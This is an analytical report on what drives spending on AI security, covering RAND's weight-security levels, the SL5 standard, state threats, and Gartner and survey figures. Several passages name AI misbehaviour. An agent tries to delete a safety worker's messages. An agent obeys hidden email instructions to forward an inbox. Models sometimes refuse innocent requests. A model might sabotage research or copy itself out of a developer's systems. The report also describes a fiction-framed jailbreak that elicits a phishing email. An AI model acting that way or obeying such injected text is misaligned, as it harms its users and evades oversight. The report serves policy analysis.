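# Who Drives Demand for AI Security: States, Companies and Criminals

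## What AI security means and how a state can drive demand for it

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems, and of the organisations that build them, against people or programs that try to steal, manipulate or misuse them. Its buyers include frontier developers, which train the most capable models, and a much larger number of deployers, such as banks, hospitals and ministries, which use AI they did not train. People in the field disagree about why these buyers spend money on security. Some think the main reason is the threat from hostile states and their spies. Others think it is companies' need for AI products that work, ordinary crime, or the wish to stop AI systems from hurting people when there is no attack.

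The dispute over who drives demand for AI security is partly factual, but it also arises because "security", "state" and "demand" each have several senses that lead to different answers.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Harriet Farlow worked on AI at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and intelligence agency, before founding Mileva Security Labs in 2023. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Farlow distinguished three things that people call AI security. The first is securing AI systems themselves, for instance by keeping an outsider from tricking a model into leaking private records. The second is using AI for attack or defence, such as searching software for flaws that the owner can repair or an intruder can exploit. The third is protecting frontier developers so that a foreign government cannot steal their models.

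A companion post, Farlow's *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), adds that working security staff often take AI security to mean managing the compliance, privacy and governance risks that come with AI. This is probably the meaning closest to what most organisations budget for. Farlow found that organisations had little interest in paying for discussions of highly capable AI, but did care about data privacy, regulation and reputation. Farlow admits that this observation is biased, since Mileva sells a training course and many of the people in question had paid to take it.

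The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the field differently. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations, names three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The last two concern AI as a tool, and none is solely about the theft of a developer's models.

Any estimate of total demand for AI security depends on how the term is defined. If a retailer buys an AI program to read its firewall logs, the purchase is ordinary cybersecurity and falls outside the definition above, because it doesn't make any AI system safer. A market estimate with a looser definition may well include it.

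### Accidents and opponents

English speakers generally use "safety" when a thing might be faulty, as in aviation, and "security" when they fear attack, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The distinction also matters politically. Experts told Axios (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, 2025) that the American and British move to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter could leave out concerns such as biased decisions if officials define the term narrowly.

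Two narrower terms avoid some of this trouble. Harm prevention means measures that stop an AI system from hurting users or third parties, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Adversarial security means measures designed against an opponent who adapts to the defence. The terms overlap, because a measure designed against such an opponent can also stop the system from hurting people.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the two terms by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. Its example shows why an opponent matters technically. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line with a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text. If noise garbles the message, the checksum Bob computes will almost always differ from the one Alice sent, and he knows to ask again. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who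 alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

Four cases test how well the line holds for AI.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) says it is a safety failure when a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm, because the model has misbehaved and neither the user nor the provider is malicious. There is no opponent, so any remedy only involves preventing harm.

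Practitioners call it jailbreaking when a user uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Rescorla repeats an example in which researchers got a model to write a phishing email by asking for a novel about a persuasive employee of a ticket seller who writes to a fan asking for credit card details. Defending against jailbreaking is adversarial security, because the user and the provider want opposite things and a user whose first story fails will try another. It is also harm prevention, because the email's recipient could lose money.

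An AI agent, which acts through software tools as well as producing text, can delete its owner's files by mistake. Rescorla describes a similar case, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety, though nobody had attacked it. An agent calls a tool by generating a special piece of text, which other software then carries out, so deleting a message and writing a bad sentence are much the same act for the model.

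The same agent opens an email containing hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, and follows them. This is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material an AI system reads make it act against its user's wishes. This case involves an attacker, and the victim is the agent's own user.

The line is least clear between the self-harm case and the jailbreak. Rescorla observes that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so ordinary users learn to try again more urgently, for example by saying they will lose their job. A distressed person who rewords a request until the chatbot complies is doing what a jailbreaker does, without malice. This is a safety problem if cases are sorted by intent, as Lin and colleagues propose, but a security problem if they are sorted by whether someone is adapting to the defence. The second test is more useful to anyone choosing a product,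 because it predicts what will work. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests. It nearly eliminates the harm from people who ask once, but someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent one-in-100 chance of getting through, succeeds at least once about 63 per cent of the time.

Even so, one product often serves both purposes. A tool that makes an agent ask permission before it deletes or sends anything limits the damage whether the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked. Rescorla reports that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave, with or without an attacker, and restrict what it can do. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the strongest states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems as a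 kind of insider threat. They find that the defences against it substantially overlap with those against foreign governments.

The cases differ in who has a reason to pay. When an agent leaks a company's inbox, the company that deployed it suffers the loss and will look for protection. When a chatbot harms its own user, the provider faces the complaints, and the money may come from a product or legal budget that nobody labels security. In jailbreaking, the customer is the attacker and is unlikely to pay to be stopped, while the eventual victim may never have heard of the provider. That leaves the provider to pay, out of conscience, concern for its reputation or legal duty. The purchase of the same filter could therefore be evidence that demand comes from criminals, regulators or concern for product quality, depending on why the buyer wanted it.

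### Model weights and the RAND scale

The argument about states is mostly about model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The model answers a user's question by passing it through many layers of these numbers. Training a model is expensive, but running it afterward is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

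Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which Rescorla calls relatively straightforward for current models with public weights. Distillation is a slower method that trains one model on another's outputs and can copy capabilities without access to the original weights.

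RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. One author came from Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. The sizes in the table below are upper bounds for one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them from the original.

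| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
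| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

An organisation reaches SL1 largely by using modern commercial products properly, with two-factor login, regular updates and a record of who opened what. SL2 requires good industry practice everywhere, including storing model weights only on servers, not laptops, and having outsiders review the defences. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, which RAND names as one of the biggest risks remaining at that level.

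At SL3 the defender must assume that an attacker may already have unexpected access. Only a few people are allowed to access the weights, through software that makes copying hard. At SL4 the defender no longer relies on software alone for critical protections, so hardware must limit how fast data can leave. RAND expects measures from this level up to cause real losses of productivity and convenience. SL5 keeps the weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except where the model is serving customers, and requires protection equivalent to what the US government demands for its most sensitive secrets. The number of independent security layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

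RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include security staff from frontier developers, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to make this possible, but leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government powers.

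RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Their opinions ranged from thinking SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Their estimates of the benefits and costs of the most expensive measures varied just as much.

The scale also covers less than its name suggests. It deals with the theft or copying of weights, and includes prompt injection only where the attack makes a system run code, so a developer at SL5 could still sell an agent that a stranger can hijack by email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. They rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights, and suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights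 and level 2 on know-how.

The scale defines its top two levels by state operations, so anyone who measures AI security with it will find states at the top. This result follows from the definitions and is not evidence of how much anyone spends to reach those levels.

### The state as attacker, buyer and rule-maker

A state can raise spending on AI security as an attacker, as a buyer or as a rule-maker.

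When a state attacks, the victim, or whoever fears becoming one, pays for the protection. As a buyer, a state spends public money to protect its own AI systems, hire testers, or subsidise protection for a private company whose models it considers important. As a rule-maker, it sets obligations, and companies pay to meet them. As Farlow puts it, "Compliance requirements create budgets". In Farlow's experience, these budgets then pay for training, which produces people who understand attacks on AI.

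A state can drive demand for AI security as a buyer, a rule-maker or a threat, and it need not play all three roles at once. Farlow helped to develop frameworks for AI governance and assurance (independent testing, auditing or certification) for organisations such as the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and writes that the first motive in such work is often compliance or risk management. When the client is a government body, the state is the buyer and may also be the rule-maker, even if no foreign spy is involved. A frontier developer that isolates its weights because it fears a foreign intelligence service is responding to a state as a threat, but it spends its own money and no rule obliges it to. A bank may buy protection against prompt injection because its supervisor asks for an AI risk assessment, although the attackers it expects are fraudsters. States drive demand in all three cases,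 but only the developer is responding to a hostile state, and only the statistics office is spending government money.

To test how much demand a state drives, one can remove it from one role and ask what spending would remain. RAND's work allows a rough version of this test for the state as attacker. It lists 38 ways of getting at model weights and finds that eight are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states. Without hostile states, developers would still need to defend against most of the list. However, those eight fall under the security levels where cost rises fastest. Hostile states could therefore account for few of the threats a developer faces but a large share of the cost of full protection. How much developers actually spend on that share is a separate question.

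One role can also lead to another. A government that fears foreign theft may impose security rules on developers at home, so that both the hostile state and the regulator drive the developers' spending. The attacker is not always foreign. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that developers will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating domestically.

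To keep these strands apart, this report uses "threat market" as a working label for the buyers and sellers grouped around one kind of threat, both those who pay for protection and those who trade in the means of attack. The term has no settled use in economics or security. The market around the theft of weights, for example, includes the developers who buy isolated data centres, the firms that test them, and anyone who sells intruders a zero-day, a software flaw the maker does not yet know about. These markets overlap, because a flaw in widely used software works against many targets. RAND notes that well-resourced attackers reuse such flaws across operations at little extra expense. A spy and a thief can therefore use the same flaw, and patching it protects against both.

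### Demand and need

Demand for AI security is the protection someone will pay for, whereas need is the protection worth having once everyone's losses are counted. Those include losses to people who had no part in the decision, which economists call externalities.

A security measure can be worth its price to society but not to the developer that would pay for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs a developer $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals its weights from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $400 million, the measure saves it $20 million a year on average, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will not buy it. If the same theft would cost everyone else $2 billion, through fraud or attacks that the stolen model makes easier, the measure saves them a further $100 million a year. The total saving is then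 $120 million a year, four times the measure's price.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's paper for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a case in which security saves a company no money. A foreign state plants backdoors in a developer's systems for use in a war. The backdoors don't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so it has no financial reason to search for them. Nevo adds that a developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage.

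RAND draws a related distinction between the commercial motive developers have always had to protect their models and the wider public's interest in protecting them. It considers it reasonable for each organisation to set its own security requirements while only its own finances are at stake, but sees a problem when the organisation's security affects society broadly.

Evidence that AI security is needed is easier to find than evidence of demand for it, and the two are easy to confuse. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the judgments of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance, and the paper also calls for public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors work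 for Irregular, and the paper discloses that several recommendations could enlarge the market for that company's services. RAND had the work independently peer reviewed for this reason. Even if the ranking is right, it only shows what informed people think would be worth having. None of them had to pay for it, and the call for public money implies that companies would not pay for those measures on their own.

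## The view that states are the main driver

Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, argue that hostile states are the hardest problem in AI security, and the SL5 Task Force has begun drawing up engineering plans based on that argument. They reason that frontier models have become strategic assets, so foreign governments want to steal or sabotage them. Good commercial security can stop criminals but not the best intelligence agencies, and stopping those agencies costs a developer more than it would gain. They conclude that demand for the strongest protection must come from governments, as buyers or rule-makers.

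This argument is mostly about the protection that developers need, and it covers only the strongest kind. To conclude that states drive most demand for AI security, one also has to believe that most of the money will go to that kind of protection.

### Models as strategic assets

The idea that governments care about AI models is fairly new. When RAND (2024) released its study of model weights, co-author Nevo said that AI security had until recently been "primarily a commercial concern". In a recorded talk, *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo began with that concern. OpenAI was then seeking a valuation of $200 billion to $300 billion, so its secrets were worth protecting. They then turned to dangers that fall mostly on other people, such as the risk that a stolen model, stripped of its safeguards, might help someone build biological or cyber weapons.

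Nevo added in 2025 that the United States was coming to depend on AI. If AI writes much of a country's software and guards its networks, an enemy who has tampered with the model can damage all of them. Nevo cites a rise of almost 1,200 per cent in the value of AI-related federal contracts, to $4.6 billion, in the year to August 2023, and attributes it to the Department of Defense. That sum covers AI of every kind, so it reflects the government's reliance on AI rather than its spending on AI security.

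Officials have since begun to act as if this were true. The US Department of Commerce reportedly told Anthropic in 2026 to cut off non-US citizens from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. After negotiations, the department lifted the controls on Fable 5, which had more safeguards, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted partners. Meanwhile, China's commerce ministry was discussing export bans on Chinese models. The columnist suspects mixed motives, because governments have often used security as a pretext for protecting domestic industry and the US administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic over military use of its technology.

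In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. It is now hard to deny that these models matter to states. But a government can treat a model as a strategic asset just by restricting who may use it, which doesn't protect the weights from theft.

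Farlow, the founder of Mileva, objects that the national-security framing shifts attention from protecting AI systems to protecting the companies that build them. Attackers already use prompt injection, poisoned training data and malicious models uploaded to public repositories against organisations that deploy AI, and even excellent defences against spies at a frontier developer do little to stop them. Farlow also worries about how governments treat a technology they regard as vital. In the 1990s, officials who feared losing the ability to wiretap suspects pressed for back doors in encryption, which would have let criminals in as well. Farlow expects similar pressure around AI, such as demands for government access or a push to deploy systems faster and accept more risk to stay ahead of rivals.

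The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also paid attention to deployed systems. They ranked frameworks for limiting what AI agents may do third for importance, less than a point behind a national strategy to deter states, and four of the paper's eighteen priorities concern agents. This answers the charge that people who fear states forget everything else, but officials and funders have less time than a workshop of specialists and may not attend to both. Farlow also has a commercial interest in the question through Mileva's training business.

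### What commercial security can stop

If the argument is right, companies should be willing to pay for protection up to about SL3, the RAND level meant to stop organised crime and insiders. RAND researchers now think this is manageable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls, which cover 31 of the more feasible ways to get at the weights and are designed so that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could get developers to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three.

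Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team in 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) judged that commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4. Anthropic's security staff grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, so at least one developer was spending a good deal on security before Nevo proposed a national programme.

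These are estimates of what developers could do, and developers have been slower. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that security assessments still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 in December 2026. Commercial motives have therefore not yet produced even the level of security they are supposed to be enough to achieve. The gap matters because criminals don't need a state's resources to get into a well-run company. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, got into Nvidia by tricking people, without any zero-days.

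A harder objection is that AI may give criminals abilities that only states used to have. Nevo grants that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company first released only to selected partners so that they could repair their software. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days across about 50 partners and wrote working exploits on its own. In 2024, Ladish said that replacing a burnt zero-day cost an attacker millions of dollars. If a model can find zero-days cheaply, criminal gangs gain one of the abilities that used to set intelligence agencies apart.

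Defenders get the same tools, as Mozilla's repairs show. But Nevo expects attackers to benefit first, because they can simply start using a new tool, while defenders must evaluate it, get approval and install it across many systems. Even a brilliant hacking model doesn't give a gang a state's ability to pass laws, call on an army or wait ten years for a planted employee to be promoted.

Under this objection, states remain the strongest attackers, but criminals could become capable of attacks that once required a state. If a gang in 2028 could do what took an intelligence agency in 2024, a developer would have a commercial reason to buy protection that RAND designed against states, and the demand would come from crime. As AI gets better at hacking, crime could account for more of the demand that the state-centred view attributes to states, unless states improve just as fast.

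### The attacker who remains

RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur had less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a developer uses for machine learning, while the most capable states had more than an 80 per cent chance. These estimates are expert judgments, not counts of actual attacks.

Lahav and Nevo offer several reasons for the gap. People from the intelligence community told them that China directly employs more than 100,000 attackers. China also requires anyone with a footprint in the country to report newly found software flaws to the government quickly, which gives its agencies more flaws than any single organisation could find alone. And states have kept techniques secret for decades. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed that a computer's electromagnetic radiation reveals what it is processing. Governments had exploited such emissions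 since the Second World War, so for about forty years companies didn't know about the attack and could not defend against it.

The 100,000 figure comes from unnamed interviewees, and the people it counts would attack every kind of target, not only AI companies. The van Eck story is better evidence, although it only lets us infer that similar secrets exist today.

Governments' own losses support the claim that state attackers are formidable. Ladish recounts how Chinese hackers took many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards, and how they stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel files. These cases also count against the idea that government money would solve the problem, since the owners had every reason to protect this material. Ladish still wants government involved, because companies have too little incentive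 to pay for SL5 themselves and because governments have the best attackers, who can test a developer's defences in ways that hired testers can't, for example by placing a spy on the staff. He thinks the best defensive engineers work at technology companies.

State attacks also create less demand when nobody detects them. Ladish says most go undetected, and points out that most of the names on leaked NSA target lists never appear in public reports of breaches. A company that doesn't know about a theft has no loss to show its board. Farlow faced a similar difficulty when founding Mileva in 2023. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, Farlow describes having to persuade people to care about a threat they had never heard of when "the only evidence for this was classified". Businesses started paying attention about two and a half years later.

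### The price of stopping a state

The draft SL5 Standard is the most detailed description of what this protection would involve. By June 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had set out 43 controls in ten families, ranging from access control and personnel security to supply chains. The controls are written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

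Developers would do their research on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, smaller enclaves would hold the weights, and only tested and signed software could run there. Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still can't steal a whole model quickly. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open problem. The rooms would normally have no windows and would be shielded against the emissions that van Eck described. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present whenever anyone was inside.

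Planning has to start early because some of the parts don't exist yet. Chips with the necessary protections take years to design, and a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the manufacturers. The task force therefore works towards 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and two people from Irregular, among others, for contributing. This help shows that developers are interested, but it doesn't commit them to building anything.

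Nevo proposes that the US government pay for much of this preparation over two to three years, in a programme led from the White House. The government would first study whether a data centre could meet SL5 at all. It would then build small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones, and finally full-size centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems in exercises, using real zero-days and physical break-ins.

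Nevo's figure is an order of magnitude with no breakdown, so it's unclear how much would go to security and how much to a data centre that somebody would have built anyway. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but says the guess isn't well calibrated.

Stronger security has drawbacks beyond its financial cost. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, listed isolated systems, tighter supply chains and restricted staff access among the necessary changes, and these could slow the development of models, The Free Press Journal reported. Protecting know-how as well as weights could mean limits on remote work and travel, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

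Protecting a finished model while it runs has become the easier part of AI security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that data centres that only run finished models can be built to SL5 today with proven technology. Because they would have limited connections and fixed software, the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Governments are the likely customers, which fits the state-centred view. Most commercial customers want models that they can reach over the internet and that improve every few months.

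Critics of this reasoning say that companies already have strong motives to keep their models out of Chinese hands. Arnold (2025) describes this position and rejects it in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, arguing that developers still operate like commercial technology companies when governments should treat them as national assets. As evidence, Nevo notes that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

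The SL5 Standard contains a better argument for the critics. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can do AI research by itself, a frontier model will earn its developer more by speeding up that research than by serving customers. The developer would no longer depend on selling access to its best model, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet. Theft by a rival would also do it more harm. It might then want something close to SL5 for its own reasons. The counter-argument is that such a developer would be racing others towards the same goal, and strict security would slow it down when speed mattered most.

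### How experts ranked the priorities

People who hold this view can also cite an expert ranking. Researchers from RAND and Irregular invited 30 senior people to interviews and held five, which helped them list 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing work on it.

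Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which a 5 became 100, a 4 became 10, a 3 became 1, a 2 became 0 and a 1 became −10. The average was the project's importance. They then calculated its cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Adding one to the existing efforts gives a new project an equal share of the credit with the others already under way.

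| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage by states | 46.89 (first) | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of intelligence with developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Frameworks for what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier simulated attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
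| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 (first) |

The deterrence strategy would commit the US government to responses such as sanctions if another state stole model weights. The hub would collect trustworthy tools and guidance, including a starting page for software developers who aren't security specialists. It ranked first for cost-effectiveness, despite having the lowest importance score of the 20 projects with published scores. It would mostly help ordinary organisations, although it would include material on defending against states.

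Deterrence's first place depends on very few people's scores, so the exact order of the projects doesn't mean much. With at most 14 raters, an average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people scored the project and gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, its score would have been 36.89 and it would have come seventh. On the original five-point scale it averages 4.0, behind intelligence sharing at about 4.3. Intelligence sharing also depends on government, so on either scale the experts want government action against hostile states.

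The authors' commercial ties also bear on the ranking. Lahav and another author co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A third author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave its reviewers the full disclosure before they began, and asked them whether the method could favour the interested parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

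The projects closest to Irregular's business, auditing protocols and specifications for simulated attacks, scored second and third for cost-effectiveness. The deterrence strategy would give Irregular nothing obvious to sell. The conflict of interest is therefore a stronger reason to be careful with the advice on testing than to doubt the concern about states.

### Need without purchases

Most of this evidence shows a need for security rather than demand for it. Nevo's data centres are a proposal, and the SL5 Standard is a draft. A deterrence strategy isn't a purchase of protection, and if it worked, developers might need to buy less of it.

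People who hold this view can reply that their argument predicts the lack of purchases, since companies won't pay for benefits that go to everyone else. That is a fair reply, but it makes the view hard to test, because both heavy government spending on SL5 and no spending at all would seem to confirm it. The clearest evidence against the view would be a developer that reached SL5 with its own money, without a subsidy or a rule requiring it.

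Nevo and the task force both want the country or the developers to have the option of SL5 in case models become dangerous enough to need it, but neither asks for full deployment. Nevo leaves open whether the government would later require SL5, pay for it or let companies choose. In the short run, preparing this option creates demand for research, pilot buildings and chip designs, a much smaller market than SL5 at every frontier developer.

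Whether the government pays for security or requires it also affects whose demand it appears to be. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal. If Congress took that advice and made SL4 compulsory, developers would pay for it. Anyone counting by who spent the money would record private demand, even though a law written out of fear of foreign spies had caused it.

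## The view that companies using AI are the main driver

Companies that use AI already pay to protect it, and analysts have started to add up this spending. Companies can buy software that screens what employees type into a chatbot or limits which files an AI agent can open. This spending gives the second view an advantage over the first, whose supporters mostly describe protection that nobody has bought yet.

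On this view, demand comes from companies that use AI, and they may buy protection for commercial reasons without considering foreign spies. A bank, for example, wants an assistant that can answer one customer without revealing another's balance. Its managers also want to pass the next audit and find out which AI tools the staff have started using without asking.

### What Gartner counts

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, puts spending on "securing AI" at $2.835 billion in 2026, 83 per cent more than the year before. It forecasts $4.783 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2026 growth rate implies spending of about $1.5 billion in 2025, so Gartner expects the market to grow about fivefold in three years.

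Gartner describes the products as software that helps organisations use AI safely, responsibly and within the rules. Its announcement barely defines the four segments it names, so the descriptions in this table use each term's usual industry meaning.

| Segment | What the products do | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Test and guard the AI applications a company builds or runs, for example by screening inputs for prompt injection | 508 | 851 |
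| AI usage control | Find out which AI services staff use and restrict what data they send to them | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | Keep a register of AI systems, the policies that apply to them and evidence for auditors | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | Sit between a company's software and the models it calls, checking permissions and logging requests | 251 | 429 |
| Other | Not specified | 1,368 | 2,292 |
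| Total | | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff an AI assistant. When an employee asks for a summary of a claim, the gateway checks that the employee is allowed to use the model and records the request. The application-security tool checks the documents attached to the claim for hidden instructions and the answer for private data. If the employee pastes the claim into a public chatbot instead, usage control should block it. The governance platform records who approved the assistant and for what purpose.

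These sums are small beside the rest of the security business. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026), an analysis of Gartner's full dataset, gives $247.5 billion as the worldwide total for information security in 2026. The share that goes to securing AI is therefore:

2,835 ÷ 247,500 = 1.1 per cent

That is about one dollar in every 87. A second sum shows how much of the market Gartner leaves unexplained:

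1,368 ÷ 2,835 = 48 per cent

Gartner calls application security the largest category of spending, but "other" is well over twice its size and makes up half of the total. Nobody outside the firm can tell whether that half pays for defence against hackers, protection from careless staff or something else.

Gartner also expects companies to spend $49 billion in 2026 on what it calls AI-amplified security, meaning existing security products with AI built in. This figure is easy to mistake for the one for securing AI, but it is 17 times larger and mostly covers AI used as a security tool. Adding the two gives an "AI security" market of more than $50 billion, of which only about a twentieth is for products made to protect AI systems.

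The small figure probably leaves out some relevant spending, though. Much of protecting an AI agent is deciding which accounts it may use, and companies already buy identity management products for that. ITPro's *CrowdStrike confirms Zscaler acquisition with $43.9 billion mega deal* cites a Juniper Research forecast that this spending will rise from $26.2 billion in 2026 to $40.5 billion in 2031, with AI agents as a main cause. If even a fifth of the increase is for agents, it comes to almost $3 billion a year by 2031, about as much as Gartner's estimate of the entire market today.

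### What security chiefs say they will buy

In 2026, several firms surveyed the people who run corporate security about where new money would go. All of these firms sell something to the industry. IANS, which sells research and advice to security teams, ran its survey with the recruitment firm Artico Search, and Muncaster reported the results in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026). The consultancy BCG ran its survey with GLG, which connects clients with paid experts, and presented the results in *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026). ETR (2026), a market research firm, sells its findings to technology companies and investors.

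The security software vendors DNSFilter and Exabeam each paid for a survey. DNSFilter, which sells software that blocks unwanted internet traffic, asked about AI tools that staff adopt without permission, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control*. Tarre (2026) summarised Exabeam's survey in *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*.

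| Sponsor | Who answered | What they were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 500 US security executives | Where additional budget will go | 69% named AI |
| BCG and GLG | 302 security leaders, in March | How AI adoption will affect total security spending over three to five years | 49% expect one or two years of increases, then normal growth |
| ETR | 517 security-focused technology leaders | Which kinds of security they will spend more on | 59% will spend more on protecting language models and generative AI, the top category |
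| DNSFilter | IT professionals, number not published in Help Net Security's account | Where the next additional dollar will go | 40.3% said AI security and governance; 25.5% said cloud security |
| Exabeam | 750 IT decision-makers responsible for security | What drives budget increases, and what they would cut first | AI, to both questions |

ETR's question comes closest to AI security as defined here, because it is about protecting AI. The IANS result is harder to interpret because its AI-related spending includes automating the work of security teams and improving identity management, according to *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026). An executive who buys an AI program to sort through alerts could therefore be among the 69 per cent without protecting any AI system. DNSFilter combined security with governance, so its 40 per cent includes people who mainly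 want an approval process.

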